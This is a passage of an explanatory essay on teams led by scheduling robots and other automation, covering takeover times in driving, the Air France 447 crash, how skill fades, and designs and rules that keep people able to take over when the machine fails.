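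When people have to ask AI for help, they can choose not to. The 33 people who never bought a hint and the 12% who said they ignored the fraction assistant got as much practice as they would have without AI, so including them makes the average harm look smaller. Workers whose tasks a robot schedules usually cannot opt out, so their average loss could be greater.

The customer-service assistant is closer to a machine that leads because it offered suggestions unasked. Workers could still reject them, and it is hard to know what would have happened if they had been required to send every one. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) studies AI that decides when to step in and how much to reveal. It treats this as a case of what education researchers call the "assistance dilemma", the choice between giving help and withholding it so that people learn. A tutor has a reason to withhold help, but a scheduling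 robot would delay the orders if it waited for workers to try planning first.

The students and programmers at least saw the problem, even when they copied the answer. The assembler gets a message telling her to start the fourth pump and may never see that there was a problem.

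## What a person must do when the leading machine fails

When the robot that schedules the pump assembly breaks down, the assembler has to take over. She has to notice the failure, find out what state the work is in, diagnose the fault, choose a new plan and carry it out. Most laboratory experiments on automation failure report a single time or score for all of this, which makes it hard to tell whether people recover badly because they have lost track of the task or because they lack the skill to do it.

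### Five steps and the time they take

Noticing a failure depends mostly on situation awareness. Some failures set off an alarm, but a scheduling robot may fail silently. In the Lego experiment, the robot sent a text message when it was time to start a job, so a crashed scheduler would have looked the same as one that had no job to assign yet. A robot that keeps sending instructions from a bad plan is even harder to catch. Noticing that kind of failure also takes skill, because someone who has never planned the work may not recognise a poor plan.

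How much a person has to find out about the state of the work depends, almost by definition, on their situation awareness. Someone who has kept track already knows most of it, while anyone else has to look around and ask.

Diagnosis relies more on skill, because the same symptom can have several causes. Sometimes it can wait, as when the assembler can start the next pump without knowing why the robot crashed. She does need to know whether its last instructions were sound and whether it will be running again in two minutes.

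Choosing a plan takes both situation awareness and skill. A skilled planner who is wrong about the state of the bench will make a plan that doesn't fit the actual situation, while a beginner may not find a workable plan even with a full understanding of the bench. Carrying out the plan depends mostly on skill, and people who follow a scheduling robot have usually kept the physical skills they need.

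If the steps come one after another, the person recovers in time when:

time to notice + find the state + diagnose + choose + act < time available

Poor awareness mainly lengthens the first two steps, and weak skill mainly lengthens the other three. The time available starts to run when the machine fails, so if nobody notices the fault for ten minutes, there are ten fewer minutes to respond. In practice the steps overlap and can change order. For example, a pilot has to keep the aircraft steady before finding out why the autopilot switched off.

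### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in driving. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, and the driver must take control when a signal comes. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers did a memory task while the car travelled at 100 km/h. The signal came when the car was seven seconds, or about 190 metres, from a collision ahead.

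Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the takeover signal, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

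Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can take over from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, so the overall average probably understates how long drivers take to respond to their first failure in everyday driving.

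The average also leaves out people who never reacted. The meta-analysis points out that collisions depend on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep, and that its data cannot show how much time would be safe.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Twenty-six people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took control when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the newspaper readers were slower and varied more. A seven-second limit would therefore have hurried some drivers, though even the slowest might have responded faster in an emergency. In a University of Southampton press release, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that drivers given too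 little time may swerve or brake harshly, endangering others in what was not an emergency.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse again when they have far too much. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Giving everyone half a minute would therefore not solve the problem. The researchers propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. This is sensible in principle, but the prediction has to be right for the slowest drivers, whose times are the hardest to predict.

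### A hand on the wheel

Much of a takeover time may be spent putting something down and reaching for the wheel rather than understanding the road. In the 2019 meta-analysis, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. The paper also cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the signal.

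Researchers also disagree about when manual driving starts. Liang and colleagues explain that some count from the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, probably because it is close to a reflex. A driver can be physically ready within a second and still not know whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

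Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver understands the situation, since a driver can brake hard simply because an alarm went off. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to look up and to switch modes. But once the analysis included a second measure of the driver's state, awareness helped little in explaining takeover time. Awareness may still matter, because a driver who knows what is around the car may steer in a better direction even without starting to steer sooner.

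What happens after the takeover is therefore a better test, and data from real roads are now available. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. Their cars controlled speed and steering, but the drivers had to keep watching the road. Most of the analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

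They measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases the gap was closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

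The takeover may not have caused the extra danger. A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, however well the driver understands the situation, and there was no comparison with people who had driven by hand throughout. Still, the result shows that the danger often peaks after the person is recorded as being in control.

The recordings also show how drivers notice trouble without an alarm. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven while the system was on. Takeovers were more likely when the car closed on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the simulated driver would have. Drivers may step in when the machine does something they would not do. A worker can notice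 a bad schedule this way only if she has some idea of what a good one looks like.

### Air France 447

Shortly after two in the morning on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its autopilot over the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders in 2011 and published a final report in July 2012.

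The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. One was flying and the other was supposed to monitor. The recorders give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". He then reads out system messages in no clear order, notices that the aircraft is climbing and asks his colleague to descend. |
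| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:50 | The other copilot starts calling the captain. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
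| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers received conflicting speeds, so they handed control to the pilots. Every speed display was working again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling, which means its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

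The pilots noticed at once that something was wrong, because an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. But the alarm drew their attention to the autopilot, and no message on the displays identified the conflicting speed readings. Within about ten seconds both copilots had said that something was wrong with the speed, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The BEA concluded that they probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings, and that they never recognised the stall.

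The pilots also lost track of the aircraft's state. The other copilot was trying to identify the fault and at first did not know that the aircraft was climbing. By the time the captain came back, he had missed the important events. He needed to question the copilots to catch up, but there was no time.

The crew's early inputs came before any of this and caused the first problems. The BEA called them abrupt and excessive, and attributed them to surprise, a lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude, and controls that were responding in an unfamiliar way. The aircraft's safety model was based on the crew first steadying the flight path and then diagnosing the fault. Because this crew did not steady the flight path, diagnosis became almost impossible. The continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the disconnection.

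Some of the equipment made recovery harder. The flight director, whose bars show the pilot where to steer, vanished and came back several times. At one point the bars signaled him to raise the nose, and the BEA thinks he probably followed them. The stall warning depended on sensor readings that the computers rejected when the measured speed was very low. It therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, and came back when the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up again.

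The investigators could not establish why he kept pulling up. They list several possibilities, including that he was absorbed in keeping the wings level, was acting on an earlier wish to climb, or believed the aircraft was going too fast.

Later accounts have often been simpler than the BEA's. Flying's *The Final Chapter*, a magazine article on the report, linked almost all of the events to "crew training and expectations". Training was a large part of the BEA's explanation, but so were the missing message, the design of the warnings and the industry's failure to learn from earlier cases. The accident is hard to attribute to two unusually weak pilots, because other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

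The crash looks more like a case of skills the copilots never had than of skill decay. Neither had ever trained in manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises had been at low altitude, with a warning they were expecting. The BEA did not show that either had once been able to do what he failed to do that night. The pilot flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly. Lack of practice may have made things worse, but a single accident cannot show how much.

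The copilots showed little sign of complacency. They had been discussing the weather, had changed course to avoid some of it and had warned the cabin crew about turbulence.

### When the scheduler stops halfway

When an autopilot fails, the pilot has to control the aircraft, but when a scheduler fails, the team has a list of unfinished jobs to deal with. The Lego task is a good example because its rules are precise. Each station takes one teammate, kit C1 comes before kit C2, and a kit must be finished within ten minutes of someone starting to fetch it. There are two fetching stations and two build stations, and the robot can only fetch.

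If the robot stops, someone who wants to reassign the work needs to know:

| Fact | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Which jobs are finished | Look for built kits at the build area. A kit missing from the fetching stations may be waiting there too, or still be in somebody's hands. |
| Who has which kit | Look or ask. The robot may have stopped with a kit it had not finished inspecting. |
| Which stations are in use | Look. The robot may be blocking one. |
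| When the fetching of each unfinished kit began | Remember, ask whoever fetched it, or consult the robot's records if they survived. |

The person also needs the rules and a rough idea of how fast each teammate works. Gombolay and colleagues measured everyone's speed in advance and gave the figures to the robot.

Suppose the robot stops six minutes into the job. In this example, fetching a kit takes one minute and building it takes four; these times are invented and slower than in the experiment. The student has just finished building kit D and finds kits B and E waiting. The assistant has just started building kit A at the other build station and will be busy until minute 10. The assistant began fetching B at minute 1, so B is due at minute 11. Fetching E began at minute 5, so E is due at minute 15.

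If the student builds B first, she finishes it at minute 10 and can finish E at minute 14, both on time. If she misremembers the schedule and thinks E was fetched first, she builds E until minute 10, and nobody can finish B before minute 14, three minutes late. Everything else she believes is true, and her plan looks fine because it breaks no rule about stations and leaves nobody idle. She couldn't spot the mistake by looking at the bench, because the two kits don't show how long they have been waiting.

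Weak skill could ruin the plan just as easily. With the robot gone, nobody is fetching, so a beginner who knows every fact in the table may decide to fetch C1, F and G before building anything. She would get back at minute 9, too late to finish B on time, and would have started three more ten-minute clocks. The questionnaire in the 2017 experiment covered these two problems separately, with one question on whether participants would know enough to produce a new schedule and another on whether they would do it well, but the paper gives no results for either.

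B takes four minutes to build and is due in five, so the student has to start it within one minute. Gombolay and colleagues report that people in their earlier work needed about three minutes to allocate the jobs, so she can't make a complete new plan first. She can start B at once and work out the rest while she builds, much as a pilot should steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. To do that, she needs to know which kit is most urgent, and asking the assistant when he fetched B would take a few seconds. She would also have to disregard any instructions the robot sent before it stopped, because it planned them for a team of three.

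Takeover times from driving are a poor guide to a case like this, because a driver who looks up can see most of what matters, while the student can't see the most important fact about the kits. She may have minutes rather than seconds to respond, but she has to use some of that time to work out what happened earlier.

### When machine leadership pays

A manager might accept an occasional bad recovery if the robot saves enough time on ordinary days. Gombolay and colleagues advise letting the robot make the decisions if people will rarely have to step in, or if a poor recovery would cost little. In symbols, let *G* be the time the robot saves per shift, *p* the chance that it fails in a given shift, and *L* the extra time the team then loses compared with a team that a person had been leading all along. Machine leadership pays if:

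*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot saves 10 minutes per shift but fails in one shift out of 50, and that each failure adds 480 minutes. Over 50 shifts, the robot saves 500 minutes and loses 480, a net gain of 0.4 minutes per shift. It would lose time overall if it failed once in 47 shifts, or if each failure added 501 minutes.

The figure for *L* is unlikely to stay the same. When the robot arrives, the team includes people who used to plan the work, and they can take over again fairly well. As their skill fades, each failure costs more. Suppose that *L* starts at 480 minutes and rises towards 720, covering half of the remaining distance every six months:

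*L*(*t*) = 720 − 240 × 2^(−*t*/6)

Here *t* is the number of months since the robot took over. These figures are invented too, because nobody has measured how fast people forget how to schedule a team.

| Months since the robot took over | Extra loss per failure (minutes) | Expected loss per shift (minutes) | Net gain per shift (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 9.6 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 600 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
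| 12 | 660 | 13.2 | −3.2 |
| 24 | 705 | 14.1 | −4.1 |

On these assumptions, the robot stops being worth using after about three weeks. A manager who tried it for 20 shifts would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure, and would probably conclude that it was saving 10 minutes a shift with no downside. Staff turnover would have a similar effect to forgetting, because new workers who have only followed the robot never learn to plan.

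A robot that failed only once in 100 shifts would be worth using even after everyone had forgotten how to plan, because the expected loss would never exceed 7.2 minutes. Bainbridge was right that people who rarely step in get less practice, but halving the number of failures is still worthwhile unless each one does twice as much harm. The case against a very reliable leading machine therefore rests mainly on failures whose harm has no such limit.

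Those are the failures the rule handles worst. It treats one loss of 480 minutes as equal to 480 losses of one minute, which is reasonable for late orders but indefensible for a crashed airliner. It also assumes that failures are equally likely on every shift. If the robot tends to fail when the warehouse is busiest, the average loss from a stopped shift will underestimate *L*. A figure based on sudden breakdowns also leaves out the damage done when a robot sends out bad schedules for a week before anyone notices.

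The chance of failure is hard to know in advance. Even after 50 shifts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one shift in 17, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the robot in the example would lose nearly three times as much as it saved.

The rule also counts only the time the team gains or loses. A worker who can plan can use that skill in other jobs and suggest improvements to this one, but neither benefit is included in *G* or *L*. The company gains the ten minutes a shift, while the worker who has to take over may get the blame when the recovery goes badly.

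## Designs and training that keep people able to take over

Most remedies for lost awareness and fading skill give people back some of the work the machine took over. This uses up some of the time the machine saves, so the remedies are worth having only if people then handle failures better. Few experiments have measured whether they do. More have tested whether a remedy helps while the machine is working, or whether people notice its mistakes.

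### Sharing the plan and trading control

Letting people make part of the plan is the most direct remedy, but the Lego experiment gives it only mixed support. Choosing their own jobs helped students know what everyone was doing, but it did not clearly help them know what the team had finished, and it was slower than leaving the whole plan to the robot. Someone who has to reorganise the work needs to know what is finished, so having workers occasionally plan for the whole team may be better than having them choose only their own jobs every day.

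Control of a task can also pass back and forth between person and machine. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested this in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, with people guiding a rescue robot from a distance. The robot could follow a joystick or drive itself to a destination. A program compared the robot's progress with progress along an ideal route and switched modes when the robot did poorly. An alarm then sounded and a synthetic voice named the new mode.

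In the first experiment, 16 people guided a simulated robot while also solving puzzles about rotated objects:

| Who could switch modes | Time to finish the course | Time per set of puzzles | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 418.5 seconds | 40.0 seconds | 43.6 |
| Person and program | 374.2 seconds | 34.5 seconds | 33.2 |
| Program only | 392.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds | 28.9 |

People finished fastest when both they and the program could switch. But they had done the person-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average shared run, and its main effect may have been to let people stop worrying. One participant said they could "completely neglect the robot" and still expect it to do something useful. That helps while the program works, but if it failed, this person would have to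 take over a robot they had not been watching.

In the second experiment, 12 people guided a real robot through university offices, looking for stuffed animals that represented victims. They took an average of 328 seconds when only they could switch modes, 350 seconds when the program could switch too, and 366 seconds with the joystick alone. Only the difference between 328 and 366 seconds was significant. Drivers and the program sometimes overrode each other. A driver might steer towards a hazard sign to read it, the program would detect that the robot had left its route and switch to self-driving, and the driver would switch back. Runs with more switches by the program took longer (*r* = 0.68), though struggling drivers would also have triggered more switches.

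Neither experiment tested whether people could still manage after the program failed. In the second, people sketched the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a floor plan after each office, which is close to an awareness test. They averaged 0.8 errors when only they could switch and 1.5 when the program could switch too. The difference was not significant, but 12 people are too few to rule out a real one.

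People may also dislike a machine that takes control, even when it helps. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) analysed the games of 29 people who steered a robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery patches. The person and the robot each had incomplete and partly wrong information about the ice. When a move looked dangerous or roundabout, the robot either blocked it or made a different move itself. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people ranked that robot last. They preferred one that blocked the move and explained why. Blocking might also preserve more skill because it leaves the next decision to the person, but the researchers did not test what people could do alone.

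The same researchers then built a robot that estimated how likely each person was to go along with it, and used the estimate to decide when to step in. In simplified form, the estimate is:

chance of compliance = (1 + times the person complied) / (2 + times the robot intervened)

A person who complied three times out of four would get an estimate of 4/6, or 67%. Teams scored higher with this robot than with one that followed fixed rules, and 17 of the 25 people in the analysis liked it best. But the goal of maximising the team's score does not include giving compliant people the practice they would need to work without the robot. By contrast, the learning-aware driving assistance described earlier helped less where the learner had more to gain from practice.

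### Taking the work back at intervals

A machine can also return a task on a schedule, even when nothing is going wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. Over three 30-minute sessions, people handled the joystick and fuel tasks while the engine gauges were automated. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Both methods improved how well people monitored the automation afterwards.

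Ten minutes out of 90 is a small burden. But the result is about noticing when the automation fails, and a brief return to manual work might improve that just by reminding people that gauges go wrong. Keeping a complex skill for years probably takes much more practice.

A team led by a scheduling robot could do the equivalent by planning some shifts by hand. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the robot saves 10 minutes per shift but fails once in 100 shifts, and that each failure loses the team 720 minutes because nobody remembers how to plan. On average, the robot then saves 2.8 minutes per shift. Planning one shift in ten by hand gives up a tenth of that saving, or about 17 seconds per shift. By the break-even rule, the practice would make up for that loss if it shortened each failure by a little over half an hour. Nobody has measured whether one shift in ten would be enough practice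 to do that.

Aviation applies the same idea over whole careers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. In a 2022 advisory circular on flight path management, it encouraged them to build this practice into their policies and training. US regulations require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, as the Air France copilots had to.

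The evidence that hand-flying practice works is indirect. Ebbatson's study and Haslbeck and Hoermann's both linked recent practice to better flying, but neither assigned pilots to practise more or less. A trial could give randomly chosen crews extra hand-flying for six months and then test all the crews in a simulator.

Practice also has to cover the right skill. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had less trouble controlling the aircraft by hand than navigating without the flight computer. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the computer's route on a moving map gets no practice at navigating unaided. Similarly, a day of fitting gaskets without the robot would not help the pump assembler if someone else planned the day for her.

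### Showing what the machine is doing

A display takes less working time than manual practice because the machine keeps making the decisions and people only have to read. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested such displays in the video game Minecraft. The person built a house from 89 pieces while a computer-controlled partner gathered materials and made parts. The partner chose its actions with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the state of the game. People saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the partner's current decision, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

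First, 48 people watched the game being played and answered questions when it paused every two minutes. The explanations made no significant difference to how well they knew what was happening. Both kinds helped them understand how the partner made decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. Some questions asked which facts the partner took into account, and the tree listed exactly those facts, so part of the improvement may show only that people had read the display.

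Another 30 people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, then built the house with the partner. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations, and slower still with more detailed ones. The tree had produced the best understanding in the first experiment but did not make either group faster.

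Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the partner would do, so reading about it only distracted them. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the dividing line after finding two clusters in the building times, and both groups were small. The partner never failed, so the experiment measured only routine performance. An expert who loses a minute to reading might save far more time in a takeover. Natarajan and colleagues also found that explanations were popular but did not raise the team's score, so designers cannot count on them to speed up ordinary work.

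A record of the work may be more useful for recovery than an explanation. In the Lego example, the student would have known to build B first if a board had shown when each kit's ten minutes ran out. The board would need to run on separate equipment so that it stayed on when the robot crashed.

The displays in these experiments did not show how uncertain the machine was. Showing this could reduce the effort of checking. If the robot flagged the few trays it had packed from an uncertain parts list, the assembler could check those and leave the rest. The flags would not help with errors the robot made with high confidence, and the assembler might stop checking unflagged trays altogether.

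### Detecting that someone has lost track

A machine could also look for signs that its partner has missed something. *HRI-SA* (Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues, 2026) presents data from 30 people who supervised simulated robots searching a tunnel and a cave after a disaster. The robots sent pictures of possible casualties for the person to check, and needed help at low roofs, narrow passages and some junctions. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

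The researchers trained programs to judge, every five seconds, whether any picture had gone unchecked for at least 30 seconds. They tested each program on people who had not contributed to its training. The best results were:

| Information the program used | Lapses it detected | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 89% | 57% |
| Pictures waiting | 74% | 67% |
| Both | 92% | 73% |

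The eye-tracking figures are doubtful. The paper reports the same numbers, including the standard deviations, for a different program that used both kinds of information, so one set is probably a copying error.

Even the best program would give a lot of false warnings. The analysis covers 28 people and about ten hours of work. At the rates it found, the program would give false warnings in about 39 five-second intervals per hour, though some of these would run together into one long warning. Lapses were also common in this experiment, taking up 16% of the time. In a job where they took up 2%, nearly four out of five of the same program's warnings would be false.

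A simple timer would detect this particular lapse better than eye tracking. The system records when each picture arrives and whether the person has opened it, so it can detect when one has gone unopened for 30 seconds. But an unopened picture does not prove that the person failed to notice it. Someone who saw the notification but was busy steering a robot through a narrow passage is also counted as having a lapse.

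Eye tracking should be more useful where the machine has no other way to detect what a person has understood, such as whether the assembler has realised that the robot went for the wrong parts. Senaratne and colleagues' data include delays in noticing that a robot was stuck or had taken a wrong turning, which people could recognise only by combining several displays. But they did not test whether a program could detect those delays, and their data do not cover failures to anticipate what a robot will need.

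Late awareness is only one of five problems in the framework that CSIRO summarises. Awareness can also be lost, wrong, incomplete or excessive, and too much of it tires people and wastes their attention. Some participants in the 2026 study complained that robot interfaces send alerts about problems the operator is already working on. A lapse detector might help by holding those alerts back. A warehouse would have to weigh that benefit against recording its workers' eyes all day.

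### Practising failures

People who have never seen a machine fail may not believe warnings that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process with a program that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might happen.

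People who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check the program's diagnoses more carefully, and they were no less likely to act on a wrong one. They seem to have learned to distrust the alarms but not the program as a whole.

This is a problem for teams led by machines, because a robot that sends people to the wrong shelves may do more damage than one that falls silent. Training should therefore include bad instructions as well as missing ones, though this may not be enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both problems, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from making errors with imperfect decision aids, and that experts make them too. The process-control experiment suggests that training can still reduce some of these errors.

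Noticing the failure is also only the first step of a recovery. A more complete drill would stop the scheduler without warning halfway through a quiet shift and have the team finish the work. The drill would cost about as much as a minor breakdown, but the manager would learn how long a real breakdown might last. Surprise is important, and the Air France copilots' stall training lacked it.

### Stopping safely or switching to a backup

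All of these remedies rely on a person to rescue the task. People in many experiments missed failures or responded late, so an engineer could reasonably argue that the machine should instead bring the task to a safe state by itself or hand it to another machine. Bainbridge accepted this in some cases.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. One NASA rule requires a robot that passes its safety threshold either to take protective action, such as stopping or avoiding an obstacle, or to ask the operator to take over safely. Only the first option protects people if the operator is not paying attention.

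A safe stop works well for a robot arm on an assembly bench, because a stopped arm usually hurts nobody. It works less well for a scheduler: if the Lego robot stops sending instructions, its teammates are in no danger, but the ten-minute limits keep running. To stop well, the scheduler would have to announce that it had stopped and leave an up-to-date list of jobs and deadlines. It would need to save this list after every job, because it could not write one after a crash.

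The machine, or something monitoring it, must also be able to detect its failures. A scheduler using the wrong parts list may still run perfectly. A separate program could check each schedule against simple rules, such as whether every kit will be finished on time, and stop the robot if the schedule breaks a rule. But that program would not catch a schedule that sent the wrong parts on time.

In other cases, stopping is itself dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a robot in the middle of an operation cannot safely stop where it is. These systems need a backup that can keep the task going at least until it is safe to stop.

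A backup helps less if it depends on the same equipment or data as the main system. Suppose the main scheduler fails once in 100 shifts and the backup fails to take over one time in 20. If the two failures are independent, both will be down once in 2,000 shifts. But if a tenth of the main scheduler's failures come from bad data that also disables the backup, both will be down about once in 690 shifts. On Air France 447, another flight computer would not have helped if it had received the same conflicting airspeed readings.

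Better backups also leave people with less practice at taking over, as Bainbridge warned, and the remaining failures will tend to be unusual ones that neither machine could handle. Better backups are still worthwhile where the system can stop safely as a last resort, because a person can then diagnose the fault without hurrying. A two-hour recovery may be annoying in a warehouse but is rarely dangerous. Where no safe stop exists, as in flight, people need regular practice however good the backup is.

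### What existing rules require

Mavridou and colleagues sorted 361 requirements from 14 sources into 21 groups. They then tested the groups on 448 more requirements from 19 other sources, in fields including aviation, health care and manufacturing. The groups that bear most closely on takeovers were:

| What the requirements concern | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the robot's status | 35 | 40 |
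| Putting the robot in a safe mode | 18 | 8 |
| Overriding the robot or shutting it down | 11 | 4 |
| Recovering from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Monitoring the person's performance | 9 | 15 |
| Warning that a decision aid has reached its limits | 3 | 0 |

Some of these rules are demanding. One from MITRE, an American research organisation, requires that the operator be able to "override the automation and assume partial or full manual control". A NASA rule requires the robot to show its present state, a forecast of its future state, and how uncertain that forecast is. Under an FAA design standard, early warnings of automation failure should allow for the time a person needs to adjust. An international robot standard allows a robot to resume after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

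Mavridou and colleagues conclude that the rules do not adequately cover failure, restart and handover. The counts are only weak evidence for this, because one clear rule about overriding a robot may be enough, and many of the requirements come from research papers and are not binding. Still, only one of the 448 requirements concerns recovery, which is strikingly few. The researchers recommend stating in advance who steadies the system after a failure, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. The Air France crew needed that division of labour but did not manage to keep to it.

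The five specialists who reviewed the groups also questioned the assumption that people always control robots. They described situations in which a robot has to guide or temporarily overrule someone, especially under time pressure. A machine-led team works this way routinely, so it needs rules about when the person's decision prevails and a way to enforce that decision.

None of the 21 groups is about keeping people in practice. The closest example is an FAA requirement that users understand an automated system well enough to monitor it. A warehouse robot could meet the override rule with a button that transfers scheduling to a worker, even if that worker has never planned a schedule.
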